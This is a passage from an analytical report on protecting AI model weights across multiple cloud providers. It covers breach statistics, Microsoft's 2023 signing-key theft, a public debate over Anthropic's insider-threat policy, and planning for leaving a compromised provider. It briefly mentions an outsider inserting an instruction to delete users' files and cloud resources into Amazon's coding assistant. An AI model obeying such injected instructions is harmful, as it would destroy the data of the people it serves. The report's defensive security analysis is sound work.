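Evidence from ordinary companies might show whether the longer list leads to more breaches. The most direct comparison is a 2019 survey by Nominet, which manages Britain's .uk internet addresses and also sold security services. Nominet polled 274 people responsible for security at large American and British organisations, according to GlobalDots' *Multicloud Businesses Face Higher Breach Risk*. ITPro's *CISOs now say cloud technology is ‘just as safe’ as on-prem* reported that 52% of those using several clouds had suffered a breach in the previous 12 months, compared with 24% of those using one. Dark Reading's article, also titled *Multicloud Businesses Face Higher Breach Risk*, attributes the difference to complexity and extra points of contact rather than weak providers.

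The gap is too large to blame on chance if each group had at least 50 respondents. The bigger worry is that company size alone could produce much of it. Large companies tend to use more clouds, and they also have more to steal, more systems to break into and more staff who would notice a breach.

Another 2019 study, the *Cloud Risk Surface Report*, points the other way. RiskRecon, which sells security ratings, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, measured severe security flaws on organisations' internet-facing systems. They found that organisations on four clouds had one-quarter the exposure rate of those on a single cloud, and those on eight had half the rate of those on four. But an organisation with many more systems could have a lower rate of flaws and still offer attackers more ways in. Companies able to run four clouds may also have better security teams to begin with.

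*More Cloudy, Less Chance of Data Breach?*, by the insurance cyber-risk analysis firm CyberCube, used a larger sample of 5,409 companies, chosen with their revenue in mind. Companies with no recent breach had installed 7.1 cloud services on average, compared with 12.3 for those with one breach and 31.6 for those with repeated breaches. CyberCube warned against reading this as cause and effect. The study also counted services rather than providers, and many services can come from the same provider.

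IBM's annual study is much newer, but it measures what breaches cost. The Ponemon Institute conducts the research, and IBM, which sells security software, sponsors, analyses and publishes it, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations, and IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. The average was $5.38 million for data in public clouds, $5.39 million for data in a mix of places and $4.56 million for data on a company's own premises, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). "Mixed" here means a combination of a company's own premises, private cloud and public cloud, so the category doesn't show the effect of using several providers. Because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the figures also cannot show what makes one more likely.

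The study offers weak evidence that breaches spanning several locations take longer to detect. They took 256 days to identify and contain, nine more than the average, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A year earlier the difference was 35 days, based on the 276 days that BigID, a data-security vendor, reported. Configuration is a more consistent concern. More than a fifth of organisations in the 2026 study reported breaches aimed at AI models or applications, and cloud configuration mistakes accounted for 27% of these, according to IBM's Japanese announcement of the report.

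A fairer test would follow similar companies before and after some of them added a provider, but this is becoming harder to do because few single-cloud companies remain. *Cloud Complexity Outpaces Security Defenses* (ADTmag, 2026) reports that 81% of organisations in a 2026 survey of 1,163 security professionals by Fortinet, another security vendor, relied on at least two cloud providers for critical work. *Cloud Complexity Outpaces Security Defenses as Multi-Cloud Becomes the Norm* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that respondents worried most about identity and access (77%) and misconfigured services (70%). Those worries fit the inventory, but they are opinions, and Fortinet sells products that address them. Together, these studies support spending more effort on accounts and settings with each new provider. They do not support any particular multiplier for the theft of model weights,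 which is rarer than the theft of customer records and attracts more capable attackers.

### Weaknesses that every cloud shares

A new provider barely adds to some items on the list, such as Nvidia's chips and their software, because the developer already has them everywhere. In July 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that connects containers to Nvidia's chips. Containers are packaged programs that share a machine but should stay walled off from one another, and the flaw let an attacker break out of one. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, cites it as a flaw that affected customers whichever cloud they used. A developer that rented machines with this software from five providers could have had the same flaw at all five.

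Clouds that companies build separately can also share flaws, because they rely on the same open-source code or similar designs. According to the Atlantic Council, nobody systematically checks whether a flaw found at one provider exists at the others. Providers also do not disclose all the flaws they can fix without customers having to act. A developer therefore cannot tell from public records how many flaws its providers share.

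Anthropic's use of four families of chips gives it some protection against losing availability, since a flaw specific to Nvidia's software should not stop work on Google's or Amazon's chips. But using more kinds of chip can weaken confidentiality, because each kind comes with its own software that an attacker could target.

The developer's own staff and systems are the largest thing its clouds have in common. Employees usually sign in to every provider through one identity system, and one pipeline builds the software that runs on all of them. An attacker who takes over a senior engineer's account gains whatever access that engineer has at each provider. RAND describes how attackers reached sensitive material at LastPass, a password manager, through an employee's personal computer, and how a malicious package got into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models.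 Switching cloud providers would not have protected a company from either attack.

These shared weaknesses undercut the objection as well as the case for diversification. Suppose the annual risk of theft is 2%, and three-quarters of it comes through the developer's own staff and systems. Moving from one provider to three would then raise the total to about 3%, rather than the 5.88% it would reach if the risks were fully separate. The developer would also gain more by securing its own sign-in system than by dropping a provider.

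### Making the list shorter

A developer can keep several providers and still give attackers fewer targets, starting by putting the weights in fewer regions. Using two large sites at each of two providers leaves four places to defend, compared with ten for a single provider used in ten regions. But distant customers then wait longer for answers, and some want their data to stay in their own country. OpenAI's arrangement to run ChatGPT on Google's machines in five countries shows the pressure to use more locations.

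Dedicated clusters, which serve only one customer, also reduce what a provider adds for an attacker. They fit RAND's advice for SL3 and greatly reduce the danger from flaws like the one in Nvidia's toolkit, because no other customer's programs run on the same machine. But the provider's control plane and some of its staff can still reach the cluster.

The most effective step is to withhold important weights from weaker sites. CyCognito, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, found easily exploitable flaws on 2% of the assets it examined at AWS and Azure, 5% at Google Cloud and more than 13% at other clouds. Customers configure many of these assets themselves, so the differences may reflect the customers as much as the providers. The Atlantic Council also warns that newer AI clouds may lack the mature security operations of the large providers, and that developers short of chips may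 be tempted to overlook this.

A provider as new as Volta could still prepare training data or run small models whose theft would do little harm. But it could not take over running the developer's best model in an emergency unless the developer first sent it the weights, probably with little time to check where they were going.

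## Judging a provider's security culture and the people inside it

Before a developer sends its weights to another provider, it has to judge how well the provider protects other people's secrets and how far it can trust the staff. Supporters of diversification argue that a wrong judgement does less harm when there are several providers, because no single company's culture or insiders can determine the outcome. The best evidence about a provider's culture comes from a 2023 break-in at Microsoft, which a US government board investigated with the company's cooperation.

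### A stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China.

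The hackers, known as Storm-0558, got into email accounts without passwords by forging tokens. A token is a piece of data that a cloud provider issues when someone signs in, to prove to other parts of the service that the sign-in succeeded. The provider signs each token with a secret key so that nobody else can make one, but Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it should not have worked on organisations' email. But Microsoft had put consumer and organisational keys on one list without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. The key and this flaw together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service.

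Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped entirely that year after a major outage linked to the process. They received no alert that an old key was still active.

The State Department discovered the intrusion, using an alert that its own analysts had written and detailed logs that cost extra. It told Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft took ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens. Few if any of the other victims had bought the logs. Microsoft could turn on the logs for those victims but could not show them what the hackers had already done. Its investigators drew up 46 theories of how Storm-0558 had got the key, including theft by an insider. They found no evidence of a malicious insider, but by March 2024 they still did not know how the group had got it.

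The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It cited the company's decisions as well as technical faults. Microsoft had stopped replacing the keys without finishing the system to replace them automatically. It had also let an engineer's laptop from a newly acquired company join its network without noticing that Storm-0558 had compromised it. In 2021 the group used the engineer's access to look for documents about sign-in systems and Azure management.

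Microsoft's public statements also counted against it. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash file, a record that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Until then, customers had reason to think that Microsoft had found the flaw and fixed it.

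The Board's findings matter to an AI developer, even though it inferred a culture from a series of decisions and studied email and sign-in systems rather than the data centres that run AI models. A provider's sign-in system also controls who can manage rented machines, and a company that puts off replacing old keys in one product may well do so in another.

### Microsoft's record since then

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still at work. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Rob Joyce credited the company with significant effort to improve its foundations, and his judgement carries some weight because he had sat on the Board. By April 2025 the programme had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

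Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97% of user-device pairs. The company has also removed 1.4 million unused applications, and more than 99% of its full-time employees have completed mandatory security training. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having met their targets, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress.

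These are Microsoft's own figures, and they mostly measure work done rather than attacks prevented. Better sign-in methods would not have stopped Storm-0558, which used forged tokens to skip the sign-in. The 98.7% that Microsoft reports for isolating credentials is more relevant, because an isolated credential works only in the part of its systems it was issued for. An attacker still needs only one credential from the remaining 1.3%.

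Outsiders found further problems in 2025. That July the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that Microsoft's sign-in system could accept a token from one organisation as proof that the holder was an administrator in another, which exposed nearly every organisation that used the system. The flaw resembled the one from 2023, but Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The same month, the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping Microsoft maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. American escorts supervised them but often lacked the skill to check their work. Microsoft ended the practice after the report. The episode suggests that even a very powerful customer may not know who a provider's insiders are.

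### Other providers' records

The Cyber Safety Review Board also asked other large providers how they protect sign-ins and found they had controls Microsoft lacked. Where possible, Google records each credential it issues and checks later requests against the record, so a forged one would fail. Amazon's customers sign each request, so a thief who intercepts one cannot use it to authorise a different action. Oracle requires every customer to have its own pair of keys, which limits the damage from losing one. The Board learned all this from the companies' own briefings.

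Google, Amazon and Oracle have all had security incidents. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In July 2025, an outsider inserted an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into a public release of Amazon's coding assistant, though Amazon said the instruction harmed no customer's resources. Oracle denied a breach of its cloud in March 2025, but later told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers.

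These cases are too different to support a ranking of the providers. Ding took Google's own secrets rather than a customer's, and the Amazon case concerned a software tool rather than Amazon's data centres. Microsoft's failures are better known partly because a government board examined them for months. Nobody has carried out a similar inquiry at Amazon or Google, although one might have found less.

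### What certificates and past incidents can tell a buyer

Anthropic requires companies that host its data or infrastructure to keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. An audit can confirm that the listed controls exist and that they worked in the cases the auditor sampled. Audits are therefore useful for ruling out a provider with no serious programme, but less so for choosing between Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all hold the usual certificates.

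An auditor working from a checklist can also miss a weakness that isn't on it. The Board found that the US government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. A provider could therefore follow the rules and still have the weakness that Storm-0558 exploited.

Past incidents show how a company behaves when something goes wrong. A buyer can see who noticed the break-in, how soon the company told its customers and whether it corrected its mistakes. Counting incidents is much less informative, because a provider with poor logs will discover fewer of them. A break-in at Microsoft might have gone undetected for longer without the State Department's extra logs and its analysts' alert.

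Incident records can also be out of date. A group with links to Storm-0558 broke into Google in 2009, and Google rebuilt its sign-in system in response. A buyer who marked Google down for that break-in in 2023 would have penalised it for the event that led to its better defences. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, but the Board published its account of that decision three years later. A developer choosing a provider in 2022 would have had little chance of finding out about it.

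A developer that spends billions with a provider can ask for more than a certificate, and it can base its questions on the Board's recommendations. It could ask how often the provider replaces its keys, how many customers a single key can affect, and whether the provider would detect a token it had not issued. The Board wanted providers to keep logs of access to signing keys for at least two years after each key expires. It also wanted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to check the large providers' practices every year and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer.

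The most useful recommendation for judging insiders is that customers receive logs of all access to their business data, including the provider's own. A developer could then investigate a technician who had no reason to access its data. But the provider produces those logs, so the developer has to trust whoever controls them. That problem was central to a public argument about Anthropic's security in November 2025.

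### Could a provider's executive order a theft?

The argument began on 18 November 2025, the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft's cloud would host Claude. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that a developer's weights can be no more secure than its providers. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

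In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these aim to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included organised criminals, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

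Habryka reasoned that the category of corporate espionage teams must include any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He inferred that Claude's weights were in many ordinary data centres, because customers could use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions. A senior executive at one of the companies could order a theft and give the thieves almost unlimited physical access, for instance by having someone change the access logs or redirect Anthropic's work to a different machine. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights from a running machine fairly easily. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he did not think the choice especially reckless.

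Two steps in this argument are uncertain. A list of regions shows where customers can use a model, but a provider may forward their requests to fewer sites that hold the weights. Habryka also did not demonstrate an extraction. He relied on the general difficulty of protecting a machine from someone with physical access to it, and on an Anthropic paper describing protections that he said most data centres did not yet have.

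Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exception for clouds. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that a change to the policy in May 2025 had dealt with the concern by excluding "sophisticated insiders". The two replies are compatible, since Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere without designing them to stop a provider's leadership. But someone who read only the first reply could easily have thought Anthropic was claiming to be safe from its providers.

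Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more directly that theft by Microsoft or Google was outside the policy's scope. He was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists at that stage of AI development, and thought that security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves would contain that danger. On this view, a theft by either company would not add much to the risks the policy was meant to control, though it might once AI became more capable.

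### Who counts as an insider

A footnote largely determined whether Anthropic had broken its policy. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access, so "sophisticated" referred to access rather than skill. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders, who had no such access. Before May 2025 it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

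The footnote did not say whether an insider had to work for Anthropic. The discussion produced three readings, and the numbers are Habryka's estimates.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | How many people | Does ASL-3 have to stop a theft ordered by a provider's executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff with access to systems that process weights (Habryka's reading) | 50–100 | Yes, as corporate espionage |
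| Anyone with such access, including providers' staff (how Habryka first understood Anthropic's position) | 2,000–3,000 | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's later explanation) | No total given | Yes, if the thieves lack that authorisation (Habryka's conclusion) |

Karnofsky rejected the idea that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought that most sophisticated insiders worked at Anthropic. He said he did not know why the footnote referred to systems rather than to the weights. Habryka replied that his original argument then applied again, because if only authorised people counted as sophisticated insiders, a data-centre manager without authorisation was an ordinary attacker whom Anthropic had promised to stop. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he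 was not personally confident of it.

The wording of version 2.2 supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and justified the May change partly by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. It also required itself to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. If Anthropic meant to exempt the staff of other companies, it should have said so in the policy, even though Karnofsky reasonably argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them.

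The number of people with access to the weights matters more than how they are labeled. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of stealing the weights. With 100 people the annual risk is 0.1%, and with 3,000 it is about 3%. These figures are not forecasts, because real insiders differ enormously in what they can reach. But they show why a developer should ask each provider how many people could get to the developer's weights. Adding a provider with many such people could create more risk than the developer removes by carefully vetting its own staff.

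### How likely such a theft is

Karnofsky doubted that the providers had teams that executives had approved to steal from partners. He also thought executives were unlikely to agree to such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He defended the 6% estimate by comparing such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which a large company broke the law at great cost to itself.

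The 6% is one person's guess at the chance of an attempted theft, not a successful one. If the three companies are equally likely to try and decide independently, it comes to about 2% each. But their motives differ. Microsoft already has rights to OpenAI's models, including the weights, so it has little reason to steal them. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and would damage both that investment and their cloud businesses if they were caught stealing its models. Such a theft would also require several people to keep quiet, and a rival that used the stolen model would risk giving itself away.

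An employee acting alone or for a foreign state seems a more likely thief, since such an employee doesn't need an executive's approval. The Ding case shows that employee theft can happen at a cloud provider, although Ding did not take model weights. ASL-3 was not meant to stop state-compromised insiders, whichever company they worked for. Outsiders can also use insiders' access without their knowledge, as Storm-0558 did with the engineer's laptop. It is unclear how Anthropic's old standard would have treated such an attack by a criminal group, because the group may be in scope while the employee whose account it took over is not.

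### What Anthropic's policy says now

Karnofsky said he would press for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole document in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone.

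Under the new policy Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, but it no longer lists required controls for future levels, an approach it found too rigid. The policy covers insiders in more detail than before, mostly in its recommendations for the industry. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use it to do much more catastrophic harm. That would probably require controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive. Neither this passage nor the change log for the four revisions since February specifies whether a cloud provider's technicians count as insiders.

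For that same level of capability, Anthropic also recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. This bears on Habryka's scenario because companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft both build AI models, so under this proposal Anthropic could one day have grounds to stop defending against their leaders. It would still have to defend against their employees and anyone who broke into their systems.

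The new policy also gives Anthropic a chance to judge a provider before signing a contract. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. If the officer can send a contract back, Anthropic could refuse to place its best models with a provider that won't say who can access them.

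### When the worst provider decides

If several providers hold the same weights, a single provider's security culture can be decisive for theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Habryka made this point in a postscript about Microsoft, whose data-centre security he understood to be substantially worse than Amazon's or Google's. He guessed that adding Microsoft as a provider had brought the weights within reach of many more attackers. He said he was not at all confident of this, and the Board's findings support it only indirectly because they concern a different part of the company.

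Even a developer that keeps its important weights away from the weaker provider needs to check what else that provider supplies. The Board found that Storm-0558 could have used the stolen key on some outside companies' applications that relied on Microsoft's sign-in service. If a developer's engineers used a Microsoft sign-in service with a similar flaw to reach their Amazon and Google machines, a failure at Microsoft could expose weights that Microsoft never held.

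Which provider's security culture matters most for preventing sabotage depends on when the sabotage happens. Suppose a developer trains a model at one provider and then copies it to two others. An insider who corrupts the training corrupts all three copies, so protection depends almost entirely on the culture of the provider that trains the model. An insider who tampers with a finished copy affects only the customers served from that site. The developer can switch them to another provider once it notices the tampering, for example by checking the file against a stored fingerprint, although a compromised machine may misreport what it is running. This limits the damage from broad sabotage, but not from an attack aimed at one customer who uses that site.

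The claim holds best for service failure. A provider with careless engineers will have more outages, but a developer with enough spare capacity elsewhere loses only part of its service, and only until it moves the work. Having a backup could even help with confidentiality. Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys after the process was linked to an outage, and a thief later used an old key that had been left active. A developer that can tolerate an outage at one provider can more easily ask for frequent key changes there, though it may not get them, since a provider usually sets such rules for all its customers at once.

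## Preparing to leave a compromised provider

A developer that finds hackers inside a provider has to judge how bad the break-in is, cut the provider's access, replace keys, check its own models elsewhere, move its work and delete what it left behind. At nearly every step, the developer depends partly on the honesty of a provider it no longer trusts.

### Learning of the compromise

A developer may learn of a break-in at its provider through its own monitoring, as the State Department did with Microsoft in 2023, or from the provider, a government or another customer. The developer can record what enters and leaves its own software, but only the provider can see what the provider's administrators do on the systems beneath that software. The provider might hide a break-in to protect its business, or might not know how far the intruders got.

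The provider also has the best evidence about whether a failure is an accident. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 12 November 2026. Before it had found a lasting fix, the company announced that it saw no sign of malicious activity, according to *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026). It later traced the outage to a fault from an earlier network upgrade, according to *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (ABC News, 2026). On the first night, customers had little evidence of the cause beyond Microsoft's statement.

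A developer may need months to be certain that a provider is compromised, so it should decide beforehand how much suspicion justifies leaving. Suppose an exit would cost $1 billion, and leaving promptly would prevent $20 billion of harm if the provider was compromised. Leaving is worthwhile once the chance of a compromise exceeds 5%. If preparation cuts the cost of an exit to $200 million, the threshold falls to 1%, so the developer can act on much weaker evidence.

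### Cutting access and replacing keys

The developer first stops sending weights and code to the provider, closes the network links between the provider and the developer's other sites, and rejects logins from the provider's machines. The developer controls its own end of those links, so these measures work even if the provider lies. Shutting down the rented machines is less certain to work because the command goes through the provider's control plane, the software that manages the machines. Intruders who control that software could report that a machine is off while it keeps running with the weights in memory.

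If a theft may be under way, the developer should cut access at once and accept an outage. If it mainly fears losing service, it can move its customers first. A limit on how fast data can leave, which RAND recommends for SL4, gives the developer more time. At an assumed 10 megabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 28 hours, so a developer that cut access after 12 hours would stop the thief with less than half of it copied. The limit helps only if the thief can't get around it, for instance by removing a drive.

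Shutting down a machine also erases its memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the intruders did. Investigators may want to copy the memory first, but the copy could contain the weights and would need the same protection.

The developer then replaces every secret the provider's systems could have read, including passwords, encryption keys and the keys that sign the developer's software. The developer has to create and deliver the new secrets without using the provider's systems, or the intruders will steal those too. If the provider runs the developer's staff sign-in service, the developer has to replace that service first, because whoever controls it can log in as an administrator and take the new keys.

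Replacing an encryption key does not protect files that a thief has already copied and can open with the old key. If the old key was in the provider's key service, the developer also has to trust the provider's claim that it has destroyed every copy. A developer that changes its keys routinely will at least know which services this breaks and can fix them before an emergency.

### Checking the models and code elsewhere

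Intruders at one provider may have used its links to other providers to alter the developer's models or software there. The developer can check a file by calculating its cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and comparing it with a fingerprint it recorded earlier and kept out of the intruders' reach.

At this stage, the developer depends on its other providers. A compromised machine could report the right fingerprint while running something else. Attestation, in which the hardware provides signed proof of what software it is running, makes this harder if the chip and its firmware are secure. The developer can also copy the file to its own machine and calculate the fingerprint there. The safest way to handle code is to rebuild it on clean machines from source files the developer has checked.

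A matching fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed since the developer recorded the fingerprint. If the model was trained at the compromised provider, someone may have corrupted it before then. The developer would have to go back to a copy of the partly trained model saved before the break-in and repeat the training from that point. That requires knowing when the break-in began, and the main evidence may be in the provider's logs. Keeping saved copies elsewhere protects against tampering and loss, but it gives thieves another place to steal an unreleased model.

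### Finding room for the work

Suppose three providers hold 50, 30 and 20 units of computing capacity, and the developer needs 85. The developer has 15 spare units, but losing any provider except the smallest would cause a serious shortage.

| Provider lost | Units left | Units short | Share of demand unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 50 | 35 | 41% |
| 30 units | 70 | 15 | 18% |
| 20 units | 80 | 5 | 6% |

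Dividing the same 100 units equally would cut the worst shortage from 41% to 22%. To avoid any shortage after losing one of n equal providers, the developer needs spare capacity equal to 1/(n − 1) of its demand. It must therefore rent 170 units (twice its demand) with two providers, 127.5 with three, and about 106 with five.

This weakens the earlier case for stopping at two providers, because a full backup gets cheaper as the number of providers grows. But if every provider holds the weights, each additional provider also raises the risk of theft. At the assumed risk of 2% a year per provider, the total risk with five providers is 9.6% a year.

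A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by storing only an encrypted copy at the backup provider and keeping the key elsewhere until an emergency. In the meantime, the backup machines can do less sensitive work, and the developer can test them with a less valuable model of the same design. Storing the copy in advance matters most where the developer limits outgoing data. An ordinary link of 10 gigabits a second can send a terabyte in about 13 minutes, but a site limited to 10 megabytes a second would take more than a day. In an emergency, that site might also be the one under attack.

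A developer does not have to continue all its work when it leaves a compromised provider. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that about a fifth of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure went to serving customers and the rest to research and development. If the developer in the example divided its work that way, it would need only 17 units to serve customers, which even its smallest provider could supply. Spending only roughly indicates how many machines each kind of work uses, but these figures suggest that a prepared developer could keep serving customers by pausing research. The research could suffer badly, especially if the developer had to leave its main training provider, which for Anthropic is Amazon.

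Anthropic probably has little idle capacity. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half its computing and infrastructure bill that quarter. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand is high, and said this capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A company in that position would struggle to replace a large provider quickly.

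Anthropic's future contracts would not help much in an emergency. Of the roughly $895.4 billion it has committed, about $213.8 billion can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier finding financing or premises. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. Many of the machines needed to fulfil the rest may not have been built yet.

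### Running the same model on different chips

Spare units are useful only if the model can run on them. If the 30-unit provider in the example used chips the developer's software didn't support, losing the largest provider would leave 20 usable units and a shortage of 76%.

Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips can all run the same model, but each needs its own software. A compiler translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip, and engineers decide how to divide the weights among chips and how precisely to store the numbers. Anthropic already has software for assigning work across its chips. Its prospectus calls this software a "proprietary orchestration layer", and it also helps keep costs down, according to Forlini. The software is a valuable start for leaving a provider, but moving every job off one provider in a day is harder than choosing the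 best place for each job in normal times.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse at different times and in different places in August and early September 2025. Users noticed before Anthropic understood the cause.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could accept much longer texts. The share rose after a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work among its servers, and peaked at 16% two days later. At its worst, the error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

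Anthropic introduced the other two faults on its TPU servers around 25 August. A wrong setting occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. A separate change exposed a hidden fault in the TPU compiler, which sometimes made the step that shortlists the most probable next tokens return completely wrong ones. Anthropic had removed a workaround that masked this fault, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Neither TPU fault affected the outside platforms through which Anthropic sells Claude.

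These faults are a reason to use several kinds of chip, but they also show why an emergency move is risky. A routine shift of work helped raise the share of misrouted requests twentyfold, and an exit would shift far more work with much less time for checks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic has to validate each infrastructure change on every platform and configuration. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered in response whether the flexibility was worth slower development and a worse experience for customers.

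The episode also suggests that sabotage could be hard to detect. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The weights could have matched their fingerprints throughout, since the faults were in the software around them. A developer checking its models after a break-in therefore needs to compare their answers across platforms as well as check their files. Even then, small differences between chips could hide a careful saboteur's change.

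### What recent outages show about moving work

In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. These outages therefore test whether customers can move their work, but not whether a developer can leave a provider it no longer trusts.

The closest case for AI developers came on 3 September 2026, when Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had trouble at about the same time. SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Some Grok services had problems for about three and a half hours. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue for higher error rates in several Claude models, which lasted until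 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI attributed its first disruption, of about 34 minutes, to a routing error, and later recorded a second period of errors.

Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, so the failure in Memphis may have caused Claude's trouble. If it did, losing a site at one of Anthropic's many providers was enough to disrupt several models, though it did not stop all requests. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies identified no common cause, so the timing may be a coincidence. Haranas also lists several Claude outages in August, when Anthropic already had several providers, so having several does not guarantee steady service.

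In March, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. When further drone activity disrupted the region weeks later, customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres. Moving to another site is a sensible response to a damaged building and doesn't require a second provider. It would help much less if attackers broke into the control plane, because the new site would run mostly the same management software under the same accounts.

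A backup can fail when it is needed, as happened in Google's London outage in October. An underground cable fault cut the main power to one of the region's three data-centre zones. Backup power did not take over immediately because a setting in the control equipment was wrong, and Google's services had problems for about six hours. A developer can look for similar weaknesses by regularly moving real work off each provider and timing how long it takes. In the capacity example, the developer would need to pause 35 units of research before testing the loss of its largest provider.

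Microsoft's November outage lasted more than 24 hours. Stanciuc reported that ChatGPT and Claude had trouble with their Microsoft 365 connectors, which link the assistants to customers' accounts. More computing suppliers would not have prevented this, because the customers' information was kept with Microsoft. A developer leaving a compromised provider might have to close such connectors itself, and its customers would lose that part of the service for as long as they stayed with the provider.

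### Deleting copies, and what leaving cannot undo

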